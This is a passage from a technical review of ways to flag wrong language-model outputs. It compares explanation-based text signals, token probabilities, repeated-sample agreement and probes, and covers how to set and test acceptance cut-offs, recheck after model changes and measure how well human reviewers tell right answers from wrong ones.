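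For most teaching moves, the model's explanations were longer when its label was wrong. The exception was getting students to relate to each other's ideas, where explanations were longer when the label was right, with a median of about 22 words. The researchers suggest that a good explanation of this move has to describe a teacher and two students. A single rule that flags longer explanations would therefore tend to flag right labels for this move instead of wrong ones.

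The random forest's F1 was above 0.85 for GPT-5 and o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, but only 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Most of this gap seems to arise because Claude's explanations of right and wrong labels are harder to tell apart, as Ahtisham and colleagues suggest. Claude's additional errors could explain a smaller part, because F1 for right labels falls when fewer labels are right. Vanacore and Kizilcec found an average precision of 0.44 for Claude, 0.48 for o3 and 0.50 for GPT-5. If the detector worked equally well on every model, these differences would lower its F1 only from about 0.82 for GPT-5 to 0.79 for Claude.

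The separate detectors for each label had an F1 of 0.86 for pressing for accuracy and 0.78 for restating, but only 0.48 for pressing for reasoning. These scores are hard to interpret without the share of labels that were right, because accepting every "pressing for accuracy" label would also score 0.86 if 75% of them were right.

### Baselines that don't use the explanation

The classroom study compares its classifiers with one another, but not with a rule that uses only the label and the name of the model that chose it. Such a rule might do well because some labels are much less reliable than others. Vanacore and Kizilcec found moderate to substantial agreement with the human labels for restating, pressing for accuracy and getting students to relate, but mostly poor or fair agreement for revoicing, pressing for reasoning and keeping everyone together.

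Suppose a model uses two labels equally often. Label A is right 80% of the time and label B is right 28% of the time, so 54% of all labels are right, the same share as in the classroom study. A rule that accepts every A and flags every B catches 78% of the errors and has an F1 of 0.77 for identifying right labels, without using any explanations.

A text classifier can learn the same rule because explanations tend to repeat the definition of the label. For example, the phrase "explicitly asks the student to provide the reasoning" shows that the label is "pressing for reasoning". Some of the detector's success may therefore come from identifying the label, as with GPT-4o's verdicts on machine-written texts. The detectors for single labels mostly avoid this problem because every explanation they receive has the same label.

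For the baseline, a team can use the error rate of each label and model combination in the training data as its risk score. This is easy to build because six labels and four models give only 24 combinations. If the explanation is useful, adding its words should predict errors in the test set better than the baseline does.

Moran and Whiting made a comparison of this kind, using logistic regressions to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They fitted these to the question, to the reasoning the model wrote while judging whether it could answer, and to the text of its attempt. They used 19 simple features of the question, such as its length and whether it began with "what" or "how", and 21 features of each of the other texts, including hedges, digits and sentence counts. They kept each question on one side of the train-test split. They compared these classifiers with the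 model's own judgement, measured as the share of 20 samples in which it said it could answer. The table shows the AUROC for two models on SQuAD and one on each of the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark and model | Model's own judgement | Question only | Question and confidence reasoning | Question and answer text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.474 | 0.662 | 0.788 | 0.766 |
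| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.634 | 0.703 | 0.756 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.635 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.543 | 0.539 | 0.858 |
| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.564 | 0.619 | 0.754 |
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.536 | 0.657 | 0.582 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.502 | 0.683 | 0.579 |

On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, the classifier that used the confidence reasoning scored 0.788, compared with 0.474 for the model's own judgement. But a classifier that used only the question scored 0.662, so more than half of that gap does not depend on what the model wrote. Features such as the question's length may indicate which legal task it belongs to, and the tasks differ in difficulty.

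On SQuAD, a set of factual questions, GPT-4o's own judgement had a higher AUROC than the classifier (0.731 against 0.683). But adding the confidence reasoning to the question helped the classifier most on this dataset, raising its AUROC from 0.502 to 0.683. Whether a text signal beats an alternative therefore doesn't show how much information it adds, because the result also depends on how strong the alternative is.

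More text did not always help. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, adding the confidence reasoning to the question and answer text lowered the score from 0.858 to 0.731. Overfitting is a likely cause, since the combined classifier had 61 features and there were only 421 SciCode problems.

#### When the test set is small

A baseline comparison also needs enough test cases to tell a real difference from chance. Susanto and colleagues used 98 multiple-choice questions from a 2025 exam for dentists training in prosthodontics, the replacement of missing teeth. They asked GPT-4o and OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, each question five times under each of three prompts. Their predictor used how often the five answers agreed and the log-probability of the answer, not the wording of the explanation. Because they had so few questions, they trained the predictor on 97, tested it on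 the one left out, and repeated this for every question.

The baseline assumed that every answer was right. The largest improvement in accuracy was 7.14 percentage points, for OSS-120B when it explained before answering. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 7 | 21 |
| Accepted | 13 | 64 | 77 |
| All answers | 27 | 71 | 98 |

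An improvement of 7.14 points is therefore seven questions, because the classifier caught 14 errors but also flagged seven right answers. If each flag had been equally likely to be right or wrong, a split at least this uneven would occur about 19% of the time. This was also the best result from six combinations of model and prompt, one of which did worse than the baseline.

Accuracy understates how useful the flags might be, because it counts a needless review and a missed error equally. Two-thirds of the flagged answers were wrong, compared with 28% of all answers. Still, 13 of the 77 accepted answers were wrong, and with so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be between 10% and 27%. Susanto and colleagues conclude that their methods are not yet reliable enough for high-stakes use.

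### Choosing a cut-off and testing it

Most classifier software predicts an error when the estimated risk is above 50%, which is rarely the best cut-off. If the scores are calibrated, a team can set the cut-off by weighing the harm an error does against the work a review takes. A team that has promised a particular error rate must also show that its accepted outputs meet it.

This test needs fresh data. The cut-off that looks best on one sample usually does so partly by luck, because an error or two happened to fall on the right side of it. The team should choose the cut-off on one set of labelled outputs, then draw a new random sample from the outputs the detector accepts and check every output in that sample.

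Suppose the team wants to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of accepted outputs are wrong, and it finds no errors in a sample of n. If the true error rate were 2%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.98ⁿ. The sample must be large enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 = 148.3

The team therefore needs 149 accepted outputs with no errors. If the true rate were above 2%, a clean sample would be even less likely. A limit of 1% requires 299 outputs, and a limit of 5% requires 59. If the detector accepts 60% of outputs, the team would have to draw about 250 to get 149 accepted ones, but it wouldn't need to read the flagged ones for this test.

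The team can allow for some errors if it decides how many before checking the sample. Allowing one error requires a sample of 236 outputs, and allowing two requires 313. Adding outputs until the result looks good would invalidate the calculation, because each extra check is another chance to pass by luck.

The smallest sample is often a poor choice because a good detector will usually fail the test. If the true error rate among accepted outputs is 1%, half the limit, the chance of finding no errors in 149 is 22%. A sample of 1,000 that allows up to 12 errors would raise the chance of passing to about 79%, while a detector with a 2% error rate would still have less than a 5% chance of passing.

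Testing several cut-offs on the same sample weakens the guarantee. With ten cut-offs, each with a 5% chance of passing wrongly, the chance that at least one passes wrongly could be as high as 50%. A simple correction is to allow each cut-off only a 0.5% chance, which raises the requirement from 149 clean outputs to 263. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method for guaranteeing selective risk includes such a correction. Alternatively, the team can test the cut-offs in order, starting with the strictest, and stop at the first failure.

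The calculation assumes that the outputs are independent and that the reviewers recognise every error. If the 149 outputs come from only five lessons, they provide less evidence, because one unusual lesson could change the result. If reviewers miss half the errors, a clean sample supports only the claim that fewer than 4% of accepted outputs are wrong.

### Rechecking after a change of model or task

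A guarantee covers only outputs like those in the sample. Althoubi tested what happens when the model changes, using a classifier that combined six signals, including agreement between repeated samples, length and hedging. The classifier had a calibration error of 0.343 when it was fitted to Google's Gemma-3 models and applied to Olmo-3, a family of reasoning models from the Allen Institute for AI. Fitting it to Olmo-3 itself reduced the error to 0.097. The classifier fitted to Gemma-3 still ranked Olmo-3's outputs almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.837 compared with 0.870.

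A calibration error of 0.343 means the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 34 percentage points. If a rule accepted answers with a predicted chance of at least 90% of being right, the share that were actually right could be far from 90%.

Differences in length may be part of the cause. On the benchmark Althoubi used for fitting, the smaller Gemma-3 model averaged 859 tokens and the smaller Olmo-3 model 6,105. A classifier fitted to Gemma-3's lengths could treat almost every Olmo-3 answer as unusually long and therefore risky. This would shift all the probabilities in the same direction and mostly preserve their order.

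This was the worst of the six transfers between model families. A classifier fitted to Qwen3 had a calibration error of 0.097 on Olmo-3, the same as Olmo-3's own classifier. When a classifier fitted to Gemma-3 was used on Qwen3, even the ranking got noticeably worse, with AUROC falling from 0.843 to 0.728. A team cannot tell in advance how well a classifier will transfer, so it should refit the cut-off for each new model.

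The older *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (2024) reports that many of the most useful features on a given dataset were the same for different models, and suggests that one logistic regression could serve several models. Althoubi's results mostly support this for ranking, but a fixed cut-off also depends on calibration.

Changing the task can harm a classifier more than changing the model. Moran and Whiting trained their classifier on one benchmark and tested it on another. Its AUROC was 0.64 to 0.68 between two mathematics benchmarks, 0.67 from SQuAD to LegalBench, and only 0.51 from LegalBench to SQuAD. All the other transfers they tested, such as those between mathematics and factual questions, were close to 0.5. If a classifier no longer ranks errors above right answers, changing the cut-off won't fix it, and the team using it would have to collect new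 labels and fit it again.

After the model changes, a team can start by labelling a few hundred new outputs and checking the AUROC. If the classifier still ranks outputs well, the team can keep the word weights and refit only the conversion from scores to probabilities, which takes far less data. It should then choose a new cut-off and repeat the test on fresh accepted outputs.

A provider may update a model without notice, or users may start asking about a new subject. The share of outputs flagged can give warning of such changes, and it can be tracked without checking whether the outputs are correct. By the earlier estimates, the classroom detector would flag 43% of labels when 46% are wrong and 21% when 10% are wrong, so a sudden move between those levels would suggest that something had changed. But the share can stay level while errors increase if the new errors come with confident explanations.

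The team should therefore keep checking a random sample of accepted outputs. Suppose it reads 50 a week and investigates whenever it finds four or more errors. If the true error rate is 2%, it will get a false alarm in about 2% of weeks. If the rate rises to 10%, the team has a 75% chance of noticing in the first week.

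## How text signals compare with token probabilities, repeated sampling and stated confidence

A text classifier is worth building only if it finds errors that other methods miss, or finds the same errors with less computation. The alternatives use the model's token probabilities, its answers when asked the same question repeatedly, its own estimate of whether it is right, or its internal activations. Repeated sampling tends to identify errors best, but it multiplies the computation needed for each answer and fails when the model makes the same mistake every time.

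### How each method works

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L

If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.81 and a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59, so the longer answer scores lower only because of its length. Perplexity, which is exp(−(1 ÷ L) × Σ log pᵢ) for an answer of L tokens with probabilities pᵢ, corrects for length and equals 1.11 for both answers.

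Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread at one step, including those of tokens the model did not choose:

H = −Σ p(v) × log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

An even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split has 0.06. Answer entropy is the average token entropy over the answer, and trace entropy is the average over the reasoning trace.

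To measure agreement, a team asks a model the same question several times with random sampling and calculates the share of responses that give the most common answer. This is simple for numbers and option letters but harder for sentences, which can express the same answer in many ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy to handle this in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect false statements in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. A second model groups two responses together if each implies the other, and the score is the entropy of the groups' shares. Ten responses split 7–2–1 and ten split 7–1–1–1 both have an agreement of 0.7, but their semantic entropies are 0.80 and 0.94.

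Stated confidence can be a percentage that the model writes next to its answer. Another version is a yes/no self-check, in which the model is asked whether its answer is correct. The score is P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no)), using the token probabilities. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the score is 0.75.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the network's internal activations, usually at the last token of the answer. Like a text classifier, it needs a sample of answers that someone has marked right or wrong.

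| Method | Access it needs | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text signals | The justification, or only its token count | Almost none |
| Answer probability or entropy | Token probabilities for the answer | Almost none |
| Trace entropy | Token probabilities for the whole trace | Almost none |
| Agreement | Permission to ask again | Several more full responses |
| Semantic entropy | Permission to ask again, and a model that compares meanings | Several more responses, plus the comparisons |
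| Stated percentage | The model's text | A few tokens |
| Yes/no self-check | Token probabilities for "yes" and "no" | One short question |
| Probe | The model's weights and labelled answers | Little, once trained |

Measuring agreement between repeated samples takes more tokens as the trace gets longer. In Althoubi's data, the two Qwen3 models averaged 6,324 tokens per answer with reasoning on, so eight samples would take about 50,600 tokens. Running the samples in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of tokens.

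### How a trace settles the answer early

Once a reasoning trace has reached a conclusion, the probability the model assigns to its answer mostly reflects how clear that conclusion is, whether or not it is right.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) examines this in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In one example, the model answered 3 inches when the right answer was 2. Its confidence in "3" rose sharply as its reasoning trace moved towards that answer, and finished higher than when the model answered without a reasoning trace.

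Each method's score is its prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the error rate falls when the least confident answers are removed, compared with removing answers at random. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one scores 0, and a negative score means the ranking is worse than random. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, and on a task of naming pet breeds.

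| Task and method | Direct answer | Prompted to reason | Version trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, answer probability | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| MathVista, yes/no self-check | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 |
| MathVista, agreement | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |
| Pet breeds, answer probability | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| Pet breeds, yes/no self-check | 0.709 | 0.314 | 0.538 |
| Pet breeds, agreement | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |

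Reasoning made the model more accurate on MathVista, but it made answer probability nearly useless for finding the remaining errors. Agreement between repeated samples became much better at finding them. Welch and colleagues conclude that agreement is robust to reasoning, but their pet results are an exception. On that task, the score for agreement fell by about half when the model was prompted to reason, and by slightly more in the version trained to reason. Reasoning also made the model slightly less accurate there.

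To test their explanation, they took about 3,900 questions where the model's trace contained its answer, blanked out each mention of the answer, and recalculated the probability of the same final answer. The score for answer probability rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 it had without reasoning. Blanking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Mentions of the answer therefore seem to cause much of the false confidence. The remedy does not suit every task. On MathVista, blanking random tokens made the ranking much worse, perhaps because it removed steps the calculation needed.

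The effect also depends on how a model was trained. *When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) gave several vision-language models the same 1,000 yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. Among "yes" answers, answer entropy had an AUROC of 0.899 for the version of Qwen3-VL-8B that answers directly and 0.492 for the version that reasons first. But for GLM-4.1V, which also reasons first, the AUROC was 0.716.

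Althoubi reports a related result for text models. He fitted a linear classifier to six signals, including the log-probability of the answer. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on. A negative weight means that a higher answer probability raised the predicted chance of error. For Qwen3-32B, the weight was negative in both modes, at −0.080 and −0.379.

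This is weaker evidence than a reversed AUROC would be, because each weight describes only what log-probability adds once the classifier has agreement and four other signals. The weight can be negative even if a higher log-probability, taken alone, goes with right answers. Althoubi also gives no margins of error for the weights. Still, the weight was negative in all four reasoning models, so a team should check the signal's direction on its own model before using it.

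### Measuring uncertainty along the trace

If the answer token comes too late to show doubt, a detector can use the reasoning steps before it. Singal did this for the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B on POPE, which contains the questions about objects in photographs, and HallusionBench, which includes illusions, charts and edited images. The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong "yes" answers from right ones.

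| Signal | POPE | HallusionBench | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer entropy | 0.492 | 0.662 | 0.432 |
| Trace entropy | 0.647 | 0.764 | 0.786 |
| Trace length | 0.710 | 0.708 | 0.776 |

Trace length did nearly as well as trace entropy on the combined data and better than it on POPE. A team can measure trace length even when the trace is hidden.

The separate figures for each benchmark are a better guide to what a team could expect than the combined ones. For all three signals, the combined figure lies outside the range of the separate ones. The published counts imply that about 8% of "yes" answers were wrong on POPE and about 30% on HallusionBench. Traces were also longer and more uncertain on HallusionBench, so both trace signals partly indicate which benchmark a question came from. A rule based only on the benchmark would have an AUROC of about 0.68. Mixing the benchmarks also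 explains why answer entropy falls clearly below chance in the combined figures but not on either benchmark alone. Singal defends the combined figures by noting, correctly, that the trace signals also beat answer entropy on each benchmark separately.

Singal looked at "yes" answers because the model tended to be more confident when it said "yes", whether or not it was right. For "yes" and "no" answers together, trace length had an AUROC of 0.686 for errors on POPE and 0.630 on HallusionBench. Trace entropy had an AUROC of 0.636 on POPE and 0.768 on HallusionBench. Splitting by answer requires only the model's own answer, so a detector could use different cut-offs for "yes" and "no", although Singal treats the split as a diagnostic tool because a deployed system does not know the right answer.

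Singal also reports that a rule based on trace length raised accuracy on POPE from 71.0% to 93.8% while accepting 62.7% of the questions. Most of that gain came from removing the 221 questions on which the model never gave a clear answer, which left 779 answers that were 91.1% accurate. Rejecting the fifth of these with the longest traces removed about 152 more answers. The length rule was useful, since about 30 (20%) of those answers were wrong, compared with 9% of all 779. But the version of the model that answers directly did better using answer entropy, reaching 96.7% accuracy on 63.0% of the questions.

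Average entropy ignores where in the trace the model was uncertain. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) instead measures uncertainty near the beginning, middle and end of each trace, how quickly it fell, and how closely it followed a straight line. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a logistic regression on these features had an AUROC of 0.727 to 0.807 across five small models. Self-Certainty, an existing measure that averages the model's confidence over all tokens, had an AUROC of 0.491 to 0.728.

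The full method uses six measures of uncertainty, some of which require extra calculations through the whole network at every step. Simpler measures based on token probabilities did nearly as well, with an AUROC of up to 0.78. On ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, the full method reached 0.799 for Llama 3.1 but only 0.519 to 0.672 for the other four models.

On GSM8K, the AUROC reached 0.801 after only 300 tokens, which suggests a system could stop a failing trace early and try again. However, only Qwen2.5, a half-billion-parameter model that does not write very long traces, had a full-trace score that high. Three hundred tokens may be most of its solution to a grade-school problem, so the result does not show that 300 tokens would be enough for a 10,000-token trace.

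Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, found that the end of a trace is the most informative part. They trained a small neural network on the confidence values of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, without the question or any of the words. The network generally separated right traces from wrong ones better when its 64-token window was near the end. This is compatible with the GSM8K result, where Grünefeld and colleagues' scores also rose as they included more of the trace.

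Wording may contain some of the same information as token probabilities. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate how decisive each step of a reasoning trace sounded. Across traces, decisiveness had an average rank correlation of 0.631 with a confidence score based on token probabilities, but only 0.104 with one based on repeated sampling. For the sampling score, the researchers restarted the model at different points in the trace and checked how often it continued in the same way.

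If the same pattern holds for errors, hedges would mostly duplicate token probabilities but could add information to repeated sampling. The study does not test this, because it compares wording with confidence rather than with correctness. Hedges and repeated sampling could also be unrelated because one of them is mostly noise. The link between wording and token probabilities can change with training. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained further on long reasoning traces, its average decisiveness on SuperGPQA fell from 0.804 to 0.463, while its token-based confidence rose from 0.739 to 0.787.

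### How much agreement adds

Althoubi's study provides the most direct comparison between agreement and a text signal, because he measured both on the same responses. Agreement was the strongest single signal overall, with an AUROC of 0.845 to 0.898 across the eight models when he combined all five benchmarks. The table compares agreement with length on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500.

| Qwen3 model | Agreement, eight samples | Length |
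|---|---|---|
| 8B, reasoning on | 0.918 | 0.868 |
| 8B, reasoning off | 0.952 | 0.838 |
| 32B, reasoning on | 0.939 | 0.865 |
| 32B, reasoning off | 0.956 | 0.854 |

Agreement between repeated samples is clearly better here, but length is unusually informative on MATH-500 and requires only one response. Whether the difference justifies eight times as much computation depends on how much harm an error does.

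Althoubi then tested whether agreement worked better when combined with length, hedging, answer log-probability, answer entropy and a probe. He fitted a classifier on all six signals using MATH-500 and applied it to the other four benchmarks, where its AUROC averaged 0.0003 lower than that of agreement alone. AUROC rose for three models and fell for five, with changes ranging from +0.030 to −0.039.

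This is good evidence against fitting a combination of signals on one task and using it on another. It is weaker evidence against combining signals at all, because most questions in the other four benchmarks were multiple-choice, where length is much less informative. A team that fits and tests a combination on its own task might still benefit. The probe looks like the best signal to add, since it received the second-largest weight in all eight models.

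He also tried using the signals to choose better answers, through confidence-weighted votes in which samples with higher scores count more. He tested seven weighted methods on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 tests showed a significant improvement over a plain majority vote, which counts each sample equally, after correction for the number of tests. Even before the correction, only five had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

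The main reason is that the weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. Liu and colleagues' neural network did raise accuracy, but only by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points on three benchmarks with 128 traces per question. That is one or two of the 300 test questions in each benchmark.

A signal that can't improve a vote can still be good at flagging errors, because voting compares answers to the same question, while flagging compares answers across questions. Suppose all eight traces for a hard question are about 15,000 tokens long, while those for an easy question are about 2,000. Length can't help choose among the eight answers to the hard question, because their weights are almost equal, but it can still show that the hard question is more likely to need checking. The 280 tests are therefore weak evidence on whether text signals can help reviewers choose which answers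 to check.

Reasoning also makes agreement somewhat less informative, as the table shows. Althoubi's explanation is that it causes a model's wrong answers to match more often. For each problem, he calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers are the same:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ (n(n − 1)), summed over every different wrong answer a

Here n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ is the number that give answer a. If three of five wrong samples give 12 and two give 15, C is (6 + 2) ÷ 20 = 0.4. Switching reasoning on raised the average in all ten comparisons of the same model on the same benchmark, such as from 0.379 to 0.509 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. The increase remained when he compared only problems on which both modes made at least two errors, so it doesn't arise only because reasoning leaves harder problems unsolved.

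### Errors that every sample repeats

In the extreme case, every sample gives the same wrong answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors. They drew 15 samples in addition to each model's main answer, and counted an error as self-consistent only if all 16 responses meant the same thing. They then tested how well several methods distinguished right answers from these errors and, separately, from all other errors. The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions.

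| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.461 | 0.882 |
| Token probability | 0.633 | 0.819 |
| Yes/no self-check | 0.625 | 0.763 |
| Probe | 0.792 | 0.925 |
| Probe plus a second model's probe | 0.866 | 0.941 |

Semantic entropy misses self-consistent errors almost by definition, because it is zero, its lowest possible value, when every sample means the same thing. If all these errors score zero, correct answers can only look equally risky or riskier, so the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5. Tan and colleagues measured slightly higher AUROCs, 0.522 and 0.543, in two of their eight combinations of model and dataset, so some self-consistent errors must have scored above zero.

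Better models may not solve this problem. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, but far fewer other errors. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the total in larger models.

A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the first model's answer to a second model and trained another probe on the second model's activations. A team without access to weights could instead ask the second model the question and flag the first model's answer if the two models disagree, although Tan and colleagues did not test this.

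Misleading documents can also produce repeated errors. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) asked three models questions with no passage, a correct passage, or a passage that another model had rewritten to include false information. Given a false passage, the models often answered wrongly in nearly all of 15 samples. On questions they had mostly answered correctly without a passage, their measured uncertainty stayed low even when the false passage led them to the wrong answer. The researchers report that probes detected unreliable answers better than direct measures of uncertainty did.

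Checking the cited evidence against the passage would not catch these errors, because the passage contains the evidence but is itself wrong. A reviewer would need another source.

#### Can text signals catch them?

Tan and colleagues did not test text signals, and Althoubi and Singal do not report how well text signals work on errors that every sample repeats. Neither study therefore shows whether a text classifier can catch these errors.

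Hedges may do poorly here. A model that gives the same wrong answer 16 times is probably confident in it and may explain it without hedging. Token probability also became much less informative on these errors, and the traces Gani and colleagues studied suggest that decisive wording tends to accompany high token confidence. Cited evidence is more promising when the input is reliable, because a mismatch between the explanation and the input can be visible even when the model is confident.

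Even a modest text signal would help catch errors that repeated sampling misses. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. All samples agree on 700 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones, so a team that accepts every unanimous answer would accept 730, of which 4.1% are wrong. If a text rule could flag half of those 30 errors and only 10% of the 700 right answers, reviewers would check 85 more answers, and the error rate among the remaining 645 would fall to 2.3%.

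A first test could use Althoubi's released records, which include the length, hedging count, answer and grade of all 74,944 responses, without generating new ones. A researcher could select the problems on which all eight samples agree and check whether length or hedging separates the wrong answers from the right ones. Because agreement is the same for all these problems, an AUROC reliably above 0.5 would show that length or hedging adds information that agreement does not provide.

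### How guessing limits every signal

Multiple-choice tests limit every signal from the model's own output, not just length, because lucky and unlucky guesses look the same.

Gemma-3-12B scores 38.6% on GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question. If the model picks at random whenever it can't work out the answer, it can work out about 181 of every 1,000 questions. Its random picks on the rest would account for about 205 correct answers and all 614 wrong ones.

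The best possible signal would rank the 181 known answers above every wrong one. It could do no better than chance with the 205 lucky guesses:

highest AUROC = (181 ÷ 386) × 1 + (205 ÷ 386) × 0.5 = 0.735

Agreement had an AUROC of 0.605 for this model, which looks less poor against the limit of 0.735 than against a perfect score of 1. Althoubi calculated this limit for all eight models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, and agreement was at least 0.094 below it in all 16 cases.

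The 0.735 limit assumes that wrong answers are random guesses. Althoubi argues that partial knowledge would lower the true limit, but false beliefs could raise it. If the model were misled on 200 of the 1,000 questions and always got those wrong, it would have to know roughly 248 answers instead of 181 to reach the same accuracy. A signal that could also recognise all the misled answers could then reach an AUROC of about 0.88. Self-consistent errors suggest that models have such false beliefs, so 0.735 is a useful reference point but not a strict maximum.

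The limit on AUROC is much higher when guesses are rarely correct. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options, it was at least 0.98 for every model in the study. Teams should therefore avoid comparing an AUROC from a four-option test with one from open-ended questions.

### Choosing a method by access

#### Text only

A team that has only stored responses, or cannot afford to query the model again, has to rely on the model's explanation. It can start with the explanation's length and add hedges, cited evidence or a word classifier only if they help find more errors on its own task. It can also use the model's stated confidence percentages if the original prompt asked for them. In Vanhoyweghen and colleagues' test, a few alarming words flagged errors better than stated confidence did, though the test made poor use of the percentages. In Moran and Whiting's comparison, a classifier applied to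 the model's reasoning about its own ability sometimes did better than the model's self-assessment and sometimes did worse.

#### Token probabilities

Answer probability is a good first choice for a model that answers directly. For a model that reasons first, trace entropy is safer, but it requires probabilities for the whole trace, which usually means running an open-weight model. Length should be the baseline, since it nearly matched trace entropy in Singal's combined results.

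A comparison between text and token probabilities also needs a fair sample. Eliseev and Maksimova (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in LLM Responses Using Token-Level Log-Probability Signals*, set out to compare a text-only classifier with one that also uses log-probabilities. To reduce the labelling work, they kept up to four of the 21 responses to each prompt, including those that a log-probability formula scored as highest and lowest risk. This removes many of the responses that are hard to rank by log-probability. It could therefore make log-probabilities look more useful than they would be on ordinary responses, a bias that a random sample would avoid.

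#### Several samples

Checking whether repeated answers agree works with any model that a team can query more than once, even if the provider hides the reasoning trace and token probabilities. It is the natural choice when errors have serious consequences and answers are short enough to compare.

A team can use text signals to decide which questions to ask again, which reduces the amount of repeated sampling. If it draws seven extra samples only for the 30% of answers with the highest text-based risk, it generates about 3.1 responses per question instead of eight. It will save fewer tokens if the rule picks out long answers, and it will miss errors in the other 70%. It should also resample a random subset of that 70% to estimate how many errors it is missing.

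#### Model weights

A team that runs its own model can use every method, including probes. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, probes trained and tested on the same dataset did best on both kinds of error. When the researchers trained the Llama 3.1 8B probe on trivia questions and tested it on science questions, its AUROC for self-consistent errors fell from 0.792 to 0.729. Like a text classifier, a probe therefore needs new labels and a new test when the task changes.

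## What human and AI reviewers can tell from an explanation

A person or another model has to judge each answer a detector flags, often after reading the explanation that came with it. The explanation may help the reviewer tell right answers from wrong ones, or it may only raise or lower the reviewer's trust in every answer. A team that counts only the errors its reviewers catch can mistake general suspicion for better judgement.

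### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates these two effects. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a reviewer distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence of an error the reviewer needs before rejecting an answer. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

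H is the share of wrong answers that a reviewer rejects, and F, the false-alarm rate, is the share of right answers that the reviewer rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of 0, and a reviewer with a lower c rejects answers more readily.

Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, with three different kinds of explanation.

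| | Plain explanations | A hedge added to every explanation | Explanations with checkable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Right answers rejected | 270 | 450 | 270 |
| d′ | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.05 |
| c | 0.26 | −0.26 | 0 |

Adding a hedge to every explanation lowers acceptance by 20 percentage points for both right and wrong answers. The reviewer catches 20 more errors but also rejects 180 more right answers, and is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is worthwhile if missing one error is worse than nine needless rejections, but the team could get the same result by telling the reviewer to be stricter. The checkable evidence also helps the reviewer catch 20 more errors, without rejecting any more right answers.

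d′ can change even when acceptance of right and wrong answers falls by the same number of percentage points. If acceptance fell from 99% to 89% for right answers and from 90% to 80% for wrong ones, d′ would drop from 1.04 to 0.38. The reviewer would reject 11 times as many right answers as before, but only twice as many wrong ones.

### How people respond to hedges

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether hedges help people notice a model's mistakes. Their 210 participants read recorded dialogues in which a person told GPT-4.1 which puzzle piece to place. For each move, participants chose to proceed, undo the move, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. GPT-4.1 had picked the right piece 36% of the time.

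Each participant saw one of five versions. The d′ and c values in the table come from the published average acceptance rates, with any response other than "proceed" counted as a rejection.

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Message and a description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 0.61 | 0.49 |
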